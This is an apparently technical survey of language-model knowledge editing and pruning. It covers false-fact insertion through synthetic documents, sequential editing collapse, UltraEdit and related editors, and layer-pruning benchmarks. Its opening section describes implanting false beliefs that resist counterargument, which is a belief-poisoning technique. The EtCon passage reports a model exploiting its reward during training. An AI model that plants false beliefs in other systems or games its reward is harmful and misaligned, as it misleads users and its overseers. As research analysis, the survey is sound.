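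The best reply to the underdetermination argument is to accept it and include more detail in the edit request. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes each new fact in several paragraphs, with background, supporting reasons and some of its implications. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the Earth's year might or might not change length, and the description can specify which. It can't cover every question, but it excludes many of the possible worlds that a single sentence leaves open.

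They used such descriptions to install 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For AlphaEdit, they split each description into single-sentence edits. For synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model wrote 40,000 varied documents consistent with the description, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama on these with LoRA, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text so that it would not bring up the new fact in unrelated conversations. They also tried system prompts written to be as convincing as possible.

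Most of the tests didn't mention the new fact. If the model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, Slocum and colleagues might ask it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Facts inserted with AlphaEdit generally didn't carry over to such tasks, while facts from prompts and synthetic documents often did. But the prompted model often gave up the fact when told to ignore what it had been taught and answer from common sense, or when another model argued against the fact over four turns. The model trained on synthetic documents usually kept the fact in both situations.

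This comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because a long description doesn't fit well into its format of subject and object. The descriptions also contain some implications, so the model may have learned part of what was tested directly from the documents. But writing oven software is very different from the training documents, and varied documents worked better than paraphrases of the description. Both points suggest that the model learned more than a set of sentences.

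The method still struggled with facts that contradict basic knowledge. After training on the inverse cube law, the model used it to solve physics problems, but it could correctly identify the law as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it.

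## How many edits can a model take?

A model can take far more edits at once than one after another. Batch editing computes a single update for many facts, while sequential editing applies each update to the weights left by the previous ones. MEMIT installed 10,000 CounterFact statements in GPT-J in one batch with 98.9% efficacy. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) used MEMIT to add such statements one at a time, GPT-J broke down after roughly 1,400 edits.

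MEMIT's formula accounts for part of the gap. Within a batch, the matrix $K_1$ holds all the new keys, so the least-squares fit balances the new facts against one another. In a sequence, each update uses only its own facts and $C_0$. Because $C_0$ comes from a sample of ordinary text and contains none of the earlier edits, the formula does not protect them.

Most practical uses need edits made in sequence, since future corrections aren't known in advance. Recent editing methods usually apply edits in successive batches, so it helps to count updates as well as edits. For example, 20,000 edits in batches of 100 are 200 updates.

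### Gradual and sudden forgetting

Gupta and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with CounterFact statements, never using the same subject twice. As the edits accumulated, they checked whether the model still gave the answers taught by earlier edits and could still do four language tasks, such as judging sentiment or recognising paraphrases.

With MEND, the model lost all earlier edits and its ability to do the tasks in fewer than 100 edits. Fine-tuning continued to add new facts, but the model retained only a handful of old ones at any time. With ROME and MEMIT, the model at first lost earlier edits a few at a time, and its answers about neighbouring subjects slowly got worse. Then it suddenly lost nearly all its edits, failed every task and could no longer take new edits. After one such collapse, GPT-J completed a sentence about the network that aired *The Tonight Show* by writing "CBS"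 dozens of times.

Models edited with ROME collapsed after 100 to 1,000 edits, each time because of a single edit. That edit also ruined a fresh copy of the model, moving the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. These experiments used ROME's original code, so the fault that r-ROME repairs probably explains most of these collapses. With MEMIT, the edit that triggered the collapse did not ruin a fresh model, so the damage must have built up over the sequence. GPT-J collapsed before 1,500 edits and GPT-2 XL at around 4,000. GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed, which testing only the edits would not have revealed.

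These experiments scored edits by comparing probabilities, as the ROME and MEMIT papers did. In 2025, the QAEdit paper applied a more realistic test after 1,000 edits in a row. Success averaged 9.3% over six editors and three models. Fine-tuning raised that average with 40.5%, while the other five editors averaged less than 3%. Fine-tuning also did heavy damage to unrelated answers, with specificity between 0.4% and 20%. GRACE left unrelated answers untouched but gave the new answer at most 2.2% of the time. Larger batches helped MEMIT and hurt fine-tuning, but on Llama-3-8B neither exceeded 30% success at any batch size.

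### How edits damage one another

A rank-one edit adds $u_j v_j^\top$ to a weight matrix. If $k_1$ is the key of the first fact in a sequence, the later edits together shift its output by

$$\sum_{j>1} u_j\,(v_j^\top k_1).$$

A term vanishes only if $v_j$ is at right angles to $k_1$, but real keys overlap. Suppose each later edit shifts the first fact's output by 5% of the original edit's size. If these shifts point in random directions, they partly cancel, and after 1,000 edits their sum is about $0.05\times\sqrt{1000}\approx1.6$ times the size of the original edit. If they all point the same way, their sum is 50 times that size. A small component that all updates share can therefore do much more damage than larger random ones.

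The same sum applies to any other input that passes through the layer, which is how edits damage general abilities. Gupta and colleagues found that the distance between the edited layer's weights and the original ones rose gradually during the slow phase and jumped at the collapse. They attribute this to the edited layer becoming incompatible with the other layers, which were trained to work with its old output. $C_0$ also becomes outdated, because it describes the keys of the unedited model and an edit to one layer changes the keys that reach later layers.

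### AlphaEdit: avoiding the old keys

AlphaEdit uses a projection to try to prevent interference. Let $P$ be the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector orthogonal to a sample of old keys. AlphaEdit's updates have the form $\Delta P$, and $Pk=0$ for any key $k$ in the sample, so the update leaves that key's output unchanged. In a real model, the sampled keys have components in almost every direction, so the method keeps the directions in which they vary least, and the protection is approximate.

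With this projection, new facts whose keys resemble old ones may require very large weight changes. If keys have two dimensions and the only old key is $(1,1)$, the projection leaves the single direction $(1,-1)$. Changing the output for a new key $(1,0)$ by one unit then takes an update of size 1.4. The same change for the new key $(1,\,0.9)$, which is close to the old one, takes an update of size 14.

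In *More Edits, More Stable* (ICML 2026), Ma and colleagues measured every update during 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that AlphaEdit's updates grew steadily. The method's results also vary a lot between models. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that after 20,000 edits from zsRE, the set of simple factual questions, AlphaEdit reached 74% efficacy on Llama 3 but scored zero on every measure on Mistral-7B.

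### UltraEdit: one regression on normalised gradients

UltraEdit, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, starts from the two vectors that MEND uses, but it has no editor network to train. For each batch and each matrix that it edits, it works as follows:

1. Run every question with its new answer through the model. At the answer's position, record the matrix's input $h_i$ and the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to the matrix's output.
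2. Join the two into one vector $z_i$ and normalise each entry, using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all edits so far (with a tiny $\varepsilon$ to avoid division by zero): $\hat z_i=(z_i-\mu)/(\sigma+\varepsilon)$.
3. Split the result into $\tilde h_i$ and $\tilde g_i$, and set the desired change in output to $v_i=-\eta\,\|\tilde h_i\|^2\,\tilde g_i$, where $\eta$ is a fixed step size of one millionth.
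4. With the vectors $h_i$ as the columns of $H$ and the vectors $v_i$ as the columns of $V$, solve

$$\min_\Delta\ \|\Delta H-V\|^2+\|\Delta\|^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \Delta=VH^\top(HH^\top+I)^{-1}.$$

Each batch updates the running statistics. If an entry has averaged 2 over 900 edits and averages 3 in the next 100, the running mean moves to 2.1. Dividing by $\sigma$ keeps the updates at a similar scale when the gradients grow or shrink. Subtracting $\mu$ removes the component that the gradients share, which adds up fastest.

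The solution has the same form as MEMIT's, with the identity matrix in place of $C_0$. In the two-dimensional example for ROME, the identity did not protect the other stored key. Gu and colleagues argue that nothing is lost, because normalisation makes the old keys' second-moment matrix close to the identity. But the vectors in $H$ are the inputs before normalisation, and rescaling each entry separately would not remove the correlations between entries, which protected the stored key in the ROME example. The case for UltraEdit therefore rests mainly on its results.

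The main comparison used 20,000 edits in batches of 100, except for WISE, which takes edits one at a time. The table shows efficacy on zsRE in percent, first under the usual test and then under a test in which the model writes its own answer and a second model judges it. RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to train an editor network over whole sequences of edits.

| Editor | Llama 3, usual | Llama 3, judged | Mistral, usual | Mistral, judged |
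|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.8 | – | 44.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 12.2 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 0.2 |
| WISE | 40.9 | 8.9 | 34.0 | 0.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.3 | 58.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RLEdit | 91.3 | 47.1 | 72.6 | 7.8 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 52.9 | 85.3 | 24.5 |

Under the usual test, UltraEdit and RLEdit both did well on Llama 3, and UltraEdit was clearly ahead on Mistral. MEMIT scored almost zero on both. With the judge's scoring, UltraEdit's success fell to about half on Llama 3 and to a quarter on Mistral. AlphaEdit was slightly more successful on Llama 3 but did more damage, with a judged specificity of 24.6% compared with 40.1% for UltraEdit.

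Gu and colleagues call their usual measure exact match, but it appears to use teacher forcing with partial credit. In one of their examples, the target answer is "Politician" and the unedited model's output is "Shician", as if the model got the first token wrong and was then given the correct one. This scoring method would also explain why the unedited models score fairly high.

### What happens without normalisation

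When Gu and colleagues removed the normalisation, average efficacy on zsRE fell from 84.5% to 36.2%, the same as the average for the three unedited models. Generalization and specificity also matched the unedited models almost exactly. So the edits had no effect, presumably because the step size suits normalised gradients and the raw ones are much smaller. Ma and colleagues got the same result on Mistral with another data set, where efficacy was 39.13% without normalisation and 39.14% for the unedited model. They describe this as a dramatic collapse, though their own measurements show that the updates had shrunk to almost nothing.

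A fairer test would choose a new step size for the raw gradients. Until someone does this, the experiment shows only that UltraEdit needs normalisation to make edits at all. In a more informative experiment, Gu and colleagues kept the normalisation but stopped updating its statistics during the run. Efficacy fell to 1.1% and specificity to 0.1%, far below the unedited models' scores, so out-of-date statistics do destroy a model.

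### Why early edits can help later ones

Ma and colleagues found that earlier edits make later ones work better for editors with running normalisation. They compared two runs on Llama 3, one with the full sequence of batches and one with only the second half, starting from a fresh model. The edits in the second half worked better in the full run, whereas they should have worked worse if each earlier edit had done a little damage.

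Their explanation is that the running statistics improve with practice. Write the gradient of an edit in batch $t$ as $\mu_t+\zeta$, where $\mu_t$ is the current average over all possible edits and $\zeta$ is the part specific to this fact. The editor doesn't know $\mu_t$ and subtracts its estimate $m_t$, which leaves

$$(\mu_t-m_t)+\zeta.$$

The first term is an estimation error that every edit in the batch shares. With few past edits, the error is large and pushes all the updates in a common direction. In the analysis, $r$ earlier batches of $n$ edits count as $rn$ extra samples for the estimate, so the error shrinks as edits accumulate and each update depends more on its own fact. Ma and colleagues prove that the error in the mean tends to zero, that the average size of the updates stays bounded, and that updates for unrelated facts become perpendicular on average.

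The proof assumes that the edits are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that gradients change smoothly with the weights, and that several quantities have finite moments. Its most demanding assumption is that the drift in the gradients' mean and covariance at batch $t$ shrinks faster than $1/t$. The total drift over an endless sequence would then be finite, so the model would have to stabilize. Ma and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing loop in which small updates limit the drift and low drift keeps the updates small. But the theorem shows only that updates stay bounded, which is not enough to make the drift shrink that fast, so the proof assumes much of the stability it is meant to explain.

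They can't observe the true drift, so they checked that the running estimates settle. This is weak evidence, because a running average gives batch $t$ a weight of only $1/t$, so it would settle even if the gradients kept moving. Their measurements of the updates are more convincing. In GPT-J, consecutive updates were nearly orthogonal with normalisation and far from orthogonal without it. This result doesn't depend on the length of the updates, so the step-size problem doesn't affect it.

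StableEdit, their own editor, extends UltraEdit by making warm-up edits before the real sequence begins and by normalising with the full covariance matrix of the gradients, which also removes correlations between entries. On Mistral, leaving out the warm-up lowered efficacy from 78.9% to 77.0%, and leaving out the full covariance lowered it to 75.1%. Warm-up edits from a medical data set worked about as well as edits from the target data, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on the facts in them. After 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a collection of real changes to Wikidata, StableEdit scored 2.8 to 5.0 points higher than UltraEdit on three models.

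### The two-million-edit result

Gu and colleagues also built UltraEditBench, a set of about two million questions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from Wikidata facts, and used all of them to edit Llama 3. Between 20,000 edits and two million, efficacy and generalization fell by only about two points, while specificity rose by more than nine (scores in percent):

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
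|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 27.3 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| AlphaEdit, 20,000 edits | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| UltraEdit, 20,000 edits | 85.7 | 81.3 | 68.7 |
| UltraEdit, 2 million edits | 83.5 | 79.1 | 78.1 |

UltraEdit's specificity is lower on other data sets, often close to 50%. These scores don't indicate serious damage, because specificity is measured by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones, and the unedited models score only 27% to 48% on zsRE. Llama 3 scores 49.5% on zsRE after editing with UltraEdit, up from 38.9% before.

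The high specificity on UltraEditBench is more worrying. The questions used to measure specificity are supposed to be unrelated to the edits, yet the model's score on them rose from 27% to 69% after 20,000 edits. At least 41% of its predictions must therefore have changed from wrong to right. Specificity would be at most 59% if it were measured as agreement with the original model's answers.

The rise has two likely explanations. The model may have learned from the edits what answers in this data set look like, since all the questions come from the same source and many answers follow a pattern, such as "community" for a type of place. With two million edits, some of the "unrelated" questions may also cover facts that other edits installed. In either case, the rise is weak evidence that the model kept its old knowledge. It also makes the efficacy score harder to interpret. After two million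 edits, the model scores only 5.4 points higher on the questions it was edited on than on the unrelated ones, so much of its improvement over the unedited model may not come from storing individual facts.

The same effect is clearer on FEVER, a data set of claims that the model must label as supported, refuted or undecided. The unedited Llama 3 scores 0.02%, far below chance, so it can't be using the expected labels. After 20,000 edits it scores 95% on the edited claims and 67% on unrelated ones. Learning to answer with one of the three labels must account for a large part of both gains.

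Gu and colleagues tested Llama 3's general ability on sentiment, paraphrases, inference and the MMLU exam after 20,000 zsRE edits and found almost no change. Ma and colleagues tested models on five language tasks after up to 30,000 edits, and those edited with running normalisation again scored close to the original. Neither team reports such tests after 500,000 or two million edits. Gu and colleagues also say they used the judge only on zsRE because of the cost. The claim that a model can take two million edits therefore depends entirely on short answers scored with the lenient test.

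### Editing for free-written answers

Two newer editors try to make edited facts appear in text that the model writes itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, divide the work into an editing stage and a consolidation stage. In the first, the unedited model writes out some reasoning for each question, and the editor replaces its answer with the new one. It then trains a few MLP layers on the result with the loss

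$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(r,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big)\big],$$

where $r$ is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability before this edit. With $\epsilon=0.6$, the gradient disappears once the probability has risen by 60%. A token that starts at 1% thus gets no further push above 1.6%, which limits the damage from each edit but also its effect.

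The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those with an above-average reward. The reward covers correctness, format, consistency and the absence of extra material. The last two keep the model from exploiting the reward. It gave both the old and the new fact when extra material wasn't penalised, and it often stated the new answer and then retracted it when consistency wasn't rewarded.

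Li and colleagues tested EtCon on Llama 3 after 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits, again with a judge. The first stage alone had a success rate of 3.3%, and the second, reinforcement learning, raised it to 67.1%. Reinforcement learning alone did little on zsRE, raising an unedited model's success rate from 2.8% to 5.2%, but after AlphaEdit it raised the rate from 18.7% to 50.4%. EtCon is less simple than sequential editing alone because its second stage trains on the edited facts again. Users who receive new corrections every week would probably have to keep repeating that stage.

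Qwen2.5-7B collapsed after 1,000 QAEdit edits with AlphaEdit. It scored zero on every editing measure, and consolidation did not raise any of these scores. Yet it scored 50.1% on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test on which the unedited model scored 9.9%. About half of the test's questions have no answer, and an empty response to them counts as correct, so a collapsed model can score higher than a working one.

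The other editor is GLIME, from Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*. At each edit it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}-\log\sigma\big(\log p(y^+\mid u)-\log p(y^-\mid u)\big)+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}.$$

The middle term uses ordinary prompts $u$ unrelated to the edits, each with a better response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$ ($\sigma$ is the logistic function). This term preserves the model's general preferences while the first term installs the new fact. The replay term repeats three earlier edits. GLIME also stores a set of earlier update directions and removes the part of each gradient that lies along them.

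Jung and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and tested the results on edits from MQuAKE, a set of questions that combine several facts. Removing replay cut success on the edited questions from 83.0% to 65.7%. Removing the preference term barely changed that success rate, at 82.6%, but cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts from 63.3% to 1.4%, so a model can apparently repeat its edits while being almost unable to use them. In a longer run on zsRE, AlphaEdit's performance dropped sharply after about 3,000 edits, while GLIME's stayed much more stable until the test ended at 5,000.

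Neither team compared its editor with UltraEdit. All three teams did test AlphaEdit on zsRE with free-written answers, so its scores give some idea of how much the tests differ. The table shows success in percent on Llama 3 or, for GLIME, Llama 3.1:

| Editor | Edits | Edited question | Rewording | AlphaEdit on edited question, same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EtCon | 1,000, one at a time | 73.5 | 63.1 | 18.7 |
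| EtCon | 3,000, one at a time | 58.2 | 48.7 | – |
| GLIME | 743, one at a time | 67.0 | 59.8 | 53.8 |
| UltraEdit | 20,000, in batches of 100 | 52.9 | 49.8 | 58.5 |

AlphaEdit does best in the test with the most edits, and batching and scoring are two likely reasons. Making 20,000 edits in batches of 100 changes the weights only 200 times, compared with 1,000 times in EtCon's test, and Jung and colleagues mainly compare strings instead of using a judge. The scores in this table therefore can't be used to rank the editors. EtCon's own decline is easier to interpret because only the number of edits changed. It lost 15 points between 1,000 and 3,000 edits while its specificity stayed around 30%, so the model was still forgetting even though it had not collapsed.

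## How much of a model can be removed?

Some models can lose half their layers before their scores on question-answering tests collapse, but removing a tenth of the layers can cut a model's score on a programming test by almost half. How much can be removed depends on the task, the parts chosen, and the amount of training afterward.

### Question answering survives longest

In 2024 experiments, Gromov and colleagues removed increasing numbers of deep layers from language models. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat at first, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The fall came when 45–55% of the layers had been removed from Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from Qwen models. After brief retraining, the loss on next-token prediction rose slowly and steadily with every layer removed, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy fell.

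The missing layers must have been doing something that MMLU doesn't measure. Gromov and colleagues suggested that deep layers might matter either for reasoning or whenever a model writes many tokens before its answer. In Llama-2-70B, scores on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text) fell as soon as any layers were removed. MMLU scores stayed flat even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, which favours the first explanation. This evidence is weak, because writing out its reasoning lowered the full model's MMLU score from about 69% to 43%, which left less room for pruning to lower it. HellaSwag is also multiple choice, so that format doesn't always protect a pruned model's score.

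### Four models without a quarter of their layers

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, measured how much performance a pruned model can recover when it is retrained on a single 80 GB GPU. They removed about a quarter of the layers from each of four instruction-trained models. Each original model then generated answers to about 90,000 prompts from Dolci, an instruction data set, and they used LoRA to train its pruned copy on those answers. The table shows the percentage of its original score that each model kept when they used Block Influence to choose which layers to remove. The classification average covers seven multiple-choice tests. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test programming, and XSum tests summarizing.

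| Model | Classification, average | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum | Generative, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 39.0 | 75.4 | 63.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 85.9 | 25.9 | 38.9 | 29.8 | 87.6 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 39.8 | 86.1 | 46.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1 | 39.5 | 50.9 | 71.5 | 6.6 | 42.1 |

Guessing inflates the figures in the classification column. For example, Llama kept 76.9% of its score on OpenBookQA, but its accuracy was 26.0% on questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. Subtracting the guessing rate from both scores on each test lowers Llama's average retention from 90% to about 76%. That is still higher than its 63% on generative tasks, but the gap is about half as wide.

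Training on the unpruned model's answers worked much better than training on the answers that came with the data set. For Llama, it raised generative retention from 32.2% to 63.4%, with summaries accounting for more than half of the gain. The choice of layers also mattered, but classification tests did not show the difference. Removing Llama's layers from the end backwards gave almost the same classification retention, 89.5%, but a generative average of only 36.6%, because the model could hardly summarize any more.

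Shrestha and colleagues also trained pruned models specifically for GSM8K. They had the unpruned models write eight solutions to each training problem, then trained all the pruned models' weights on about 54,000 of these solutions. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, still below its original 89.4% even though GSM8K problems had guided the choice of which layers to remove. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning.

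They describe this as a favourable setting for recovery, but their own results cast doubt on that. Llama with eight layers missing scored 60.1% on GSM8K after LoRA training on the broader Dolci answers, compared with 51.5% after full training on GSM8K alone, so the lower score is not the most that can be recovered. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K after the Dolci training also helped somewhat, raising Qwen's retention from 33% to 42% and Mistral's accuracy to 28.5%, though Mistral's score dropped sharply when the training went on too long.

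Removing fewer layers does less damage, but also saves less time. For Llama with Block Influence and the same Dolci training, retention in percent and speed were:

| Layers removed, of 32 | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.6 | 75.5 | 55.8 | 96.3 | 1.13× |
| 6 | 81.8 | 65.5 | 53.0 | 78.8 | 1.23× |
| 8 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 39.0 | 75.4 | 1.30× |

Shrestha and colleagues call removing three to six layers a favourable trade-off. It may be one for summaries or simple maths, but it looks poor for programming. Removing three layers made the model 13% faster, but it lost 44% of its MBPP+ score.

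### Arithmetic and brackets

Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, without retraining. Removing some layers made almost no difference. Removing others sharply lowered scores on GSM8K (math) or HumanEval+ (coding), though summarization was mostly unaffected.

Some of these drops occur because the model repeats itself endlessly, but this doesn't explain all of them, although earlier work often blamed such failures on it. When layers near those that mattered most for maths and code were removed from Qwen and Llama, the text remained largely fluent. Mistral without layer 24 kept rambling after a valid answer, yet its task scores did not fall.

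Many of the fluent solutions contained wrong arithmetic. In one, a pruned model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens that each laid 6 eggs a day, then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. The researchers tested arithmetic separately with 200 questions that have single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" They measured the probability of the correct digit and checked whether it ranked first among the ten digits. Removing layers near the middle of Llama lowered both measures substantially. The model had to produce only one token, so these errors can't have built up over a long answer.

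The layers that mattered for arithmetic were largely the same ones that mattered for GSM8K, which suggests that bad arithmetic causes many of the wrong solutions. But this is a correlation across layers, and removing a layer may damage several abilities at once.

In code, the equivalent failure was mismatched brackets. One pruned model opened an index with a square bracket and closed it with a round one, so the program could not run. Removing layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased the number of programs with unbalanced brackets. Other errors included undefined variables and, in Mistral, malformed markers around the code.

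Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average arithmetic accuracy across three model families to 29%, and retraining on the unpruned models' answers recovered only part of the loss. Llama did comparatively well, ending at about 50%, down from 60% before pruning. The retrained models still wrote invalid code, especially on MBPP+, which only describes the task, while HumanEval+ also supplies the first lines of the function. Qwen's HumanEval+ programs were more often valid, but many of them gave wrong results.

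### How far more training can go

Part of the damage has a simple cause that is cheap to repair. Because the residual stream grows longer with depth, the layer after a gap receives a shorter vector than before, and its own output is then too large relative to the stream. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models*, insert one matrix at the gap to correct the mismatch:

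1. They rotate the stream with a Hadamard matrix $H$, which spreads the huge values of a few special tokens evenly over all entries.
2. For each entry $k$ of the rotated stream, they use calibration text to compute $d_k$, the average size after the removed layers divided by the average size before them.
3. They multiply each entry by its $d_k$ and rotate back, which amounts to multiplying the stream by $P=H\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,H^\top$.

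This matrix let Llama-3-8B keep 94.2% of its question-answering performance after 5 of its 32 layers were removed, compared with 90.8% for the best earlier method. Half an hour of distillation, training only the matrix, raised the figure to 95.2%. But pruned models again do best on these tests, and a matrix that mostly rescales the residual stream is unlikely to replace the calculations that the removed layers did.

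Shrestha and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, a public model that Nvidia made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and distilling on about 94 billion tokens. They trained it further on their Dolci answers because the released version had not learned to follow instructions. It then scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, which is 49% and 34% of the unpruned model's scores. Pruning cut accuracy on the single-digit arithmetic questions from 58% to 13%, and even the long distillation did not restore the ability.

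Shrestha and colleagues treat this case as only suggestive. Minitron lost twice the share of layers that their own models did, and its developers chose the layers to remove and the training data differently. The developers also report stronger results after additional stages, including fine-tuning on maths and code, that the public version did not go through.

The Ministral 3 models show that a pruned model can regain or relearn reasoning with enough training. The 8B and 3B versions have fewer layers than their 24-billion-weight parent, yet both beat it on the MATH benchmark after 1 to 3 trillion tokens of training. Such a recovery may take far more computation than one GPU can provide.

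### Why multiple-choice tests flatter pruned models

The contrast between test formats is most extreme without any retraining. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed either eight attention blocks or eight MLPs from Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Test, accuracy or score in percent | Full model | 8 attention blocks removed | 8 MLPs removed |
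|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average of five | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| Generation, average of five | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

With eight MLPs removed, the model lost only three points on MMLU but solved no GSM8K problems. After a similar cut, Qwen2.5-7B produced only repeated fragments such as "and your and your".

He and colleagues trace the contrast to the last steps of the computation. When they replaced one layer at a time with its pruned version, the residual stream and the token scores kept almost the same direction, but the probabilities changed a lot. For token scores $z$ and a small change $\Delta z$, the loss of cosine similarity is approximately

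$$1-\cos(z,\,z+\Delta z)\approx\frac{\|\Delta z_\perp\|^2}{2\,\|z\|^2},$$

where $\Delta z_\perp$ is the part of the change at right angles to $z$. With tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, $\|z\|$ is large, so lowering one token's score by 1.5 hardly affects the cosine. But the softmax is exponential, so the same change divides that token's probability relative to every other token by $e^{1.5}\approx4.5$.

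A multiple-choice test compares only the tokens or answers on offer, and does so once per question. It does not detect whether pruning has made some unrelated word the model's most likely output. In free writing, the model would produce that word, which would then become part of the input for everything after it. If a model chooses an acceptable token 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete a single-token answer correctly 99% of the time, but a 100-token solution only 37% of the time.

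The softmax is the weakest part of this explanation. It never changes which token ranks first, so it can't cause errors when a model always outputs its top token. In that case, the ranking must have already changed in the scores before the softmax, where a small shift can be enough to swap two tokens with similar scores. Accumulating errors also can't explain the failures at single-digit arithmetic. A pruned model seems to fail both because it has lost abilities and because the test format magnifies small errors.

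Supplying the correct answer also helps by itself. *The Benchmark Illusion* tests Qwen3-8B, with half its weights removed by Wanda, on the same questions in three formats. The model lost 21% of the accuracy available to lose when it had to answer freely, 10% when the prompt listed four options but the model still wrote its answer, and 5% when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the options. In a control test, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 75.8% when the list included the right answer but fell to 42.2% when every option was wrong, so the list didn't help only by showing what an answer should look like.

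The damage also varied widely by language. Accuracy on free-form answers fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili, so a developer who tests only in English could miss most of the damage.

### Removing layers or narrowing them

All the structured cuts described so far removed whole layers or blocks. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues compared this approach with width pruning at equal sparsity and without recovery training. Their method, Putri, removes MLP neurons with small activations, then refits the remaining down-projection weights by least squares to keep the projection's output as close as possible to the original. It also removes individual key-value heads. An earlier method, 2SSP, removes neurons without refitting and drops entire attention blocks. BlockPruner and EvoPress search for whole attention blocks and MLPs to remove.

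The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 (∞ means that the value was too large to compute):

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, 25% | 37.5% | 50% | Qwen3-32B, 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Whole layers, angle between streams | 2,976 | 111,616 | 52,736 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Whole layers, Block Influence | 260 | 8,640 | 14,208 | 14.2 | 28.4 | ∞ |
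| BlockPruner | 14.7 | 27.0 | 163 | 10.1 | 14.2 | 39.3 |
| EvoPress | 13.6 | 26.3 | 148 | – | – | – |
| 2SSP | 12.0 | 20.4 | 34.8 | 10.0 | 13.4 | 19.4 |
| Putri | 11.8 | 17.5 | 39.3 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 15.2 |

Narrowing the layers does better at every sparsity level, and its lead grows with sparsity, probably partly because it can choose among hundreds of thousands of neurons instead of a few dozen layers. The comparison disadvantages the two whole-layer methods in the second and third rows, since Gromov and colleagues designed theirs to be followed by retraining. Removing attention blocks and MLPs separately avoids most of the whole-layer methods' losses at 25% sparsity, but not at 50%.

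Perplexity understates how much these models have lost. At 50% sparsity, Putri roughly doubles the perplexity of Qwen3-14B, from 8.6 to 18.2, but cuts its MMLU score from 77.3% to 23.8%, slightly below guessing. The model's average over six multiple-choice tests falls from 72.3% to 45.1%, where guessing would score about 33%.

High perplexity before retraining can be just as misleading. Removing a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers by Block Influence gives a perplexity of 260 here. But when Shrestha and colleagues cut the instruction-trained version by the same share and then retrained it, it kept 98% of its MMLU score.

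Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues argue that pruning is worthwhile only when it removes at least 90% of a model. No current method comes close to doing that while keeping the model useful. At 75% sparsity, none of the six methods averaged more than 34.6% on the tests for Qwen3-14B. At 90%, even the lowest perplexity on Qwen3-32B, achieved by Putri, was 370.

### Larger models and mixtures of experts

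Larger models tolerate pruning better. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* uses gradient descent to learn which attention heads and neurons to remove. Removing half of them lowered the average score on nine multiple-choice tests by 17.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 16.2 for the 8B model, 13.1 for the 14B and 5.6 for the 32B. Learning what to remove also seems to preserve more than scoring components once, as Putri does. At 50% sparsity, Qwen3-14B had a perplexity of 14.2 with the learned method, compared with 18.2 with Putri, and its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was 71.7% compared with 48.8%.

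The same method works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends every token to a few of them. It removes neurons inside the experts and leaves attention unchanged. The results for the two largest Qwen3 models tested are below. Perplexity was measured on WikiText-2 for the 32B model and on C4 for the mixture-of-experts model, so it can be compared only within each model.

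| Model | Sparsity | Perplexity | Average of nine tests | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
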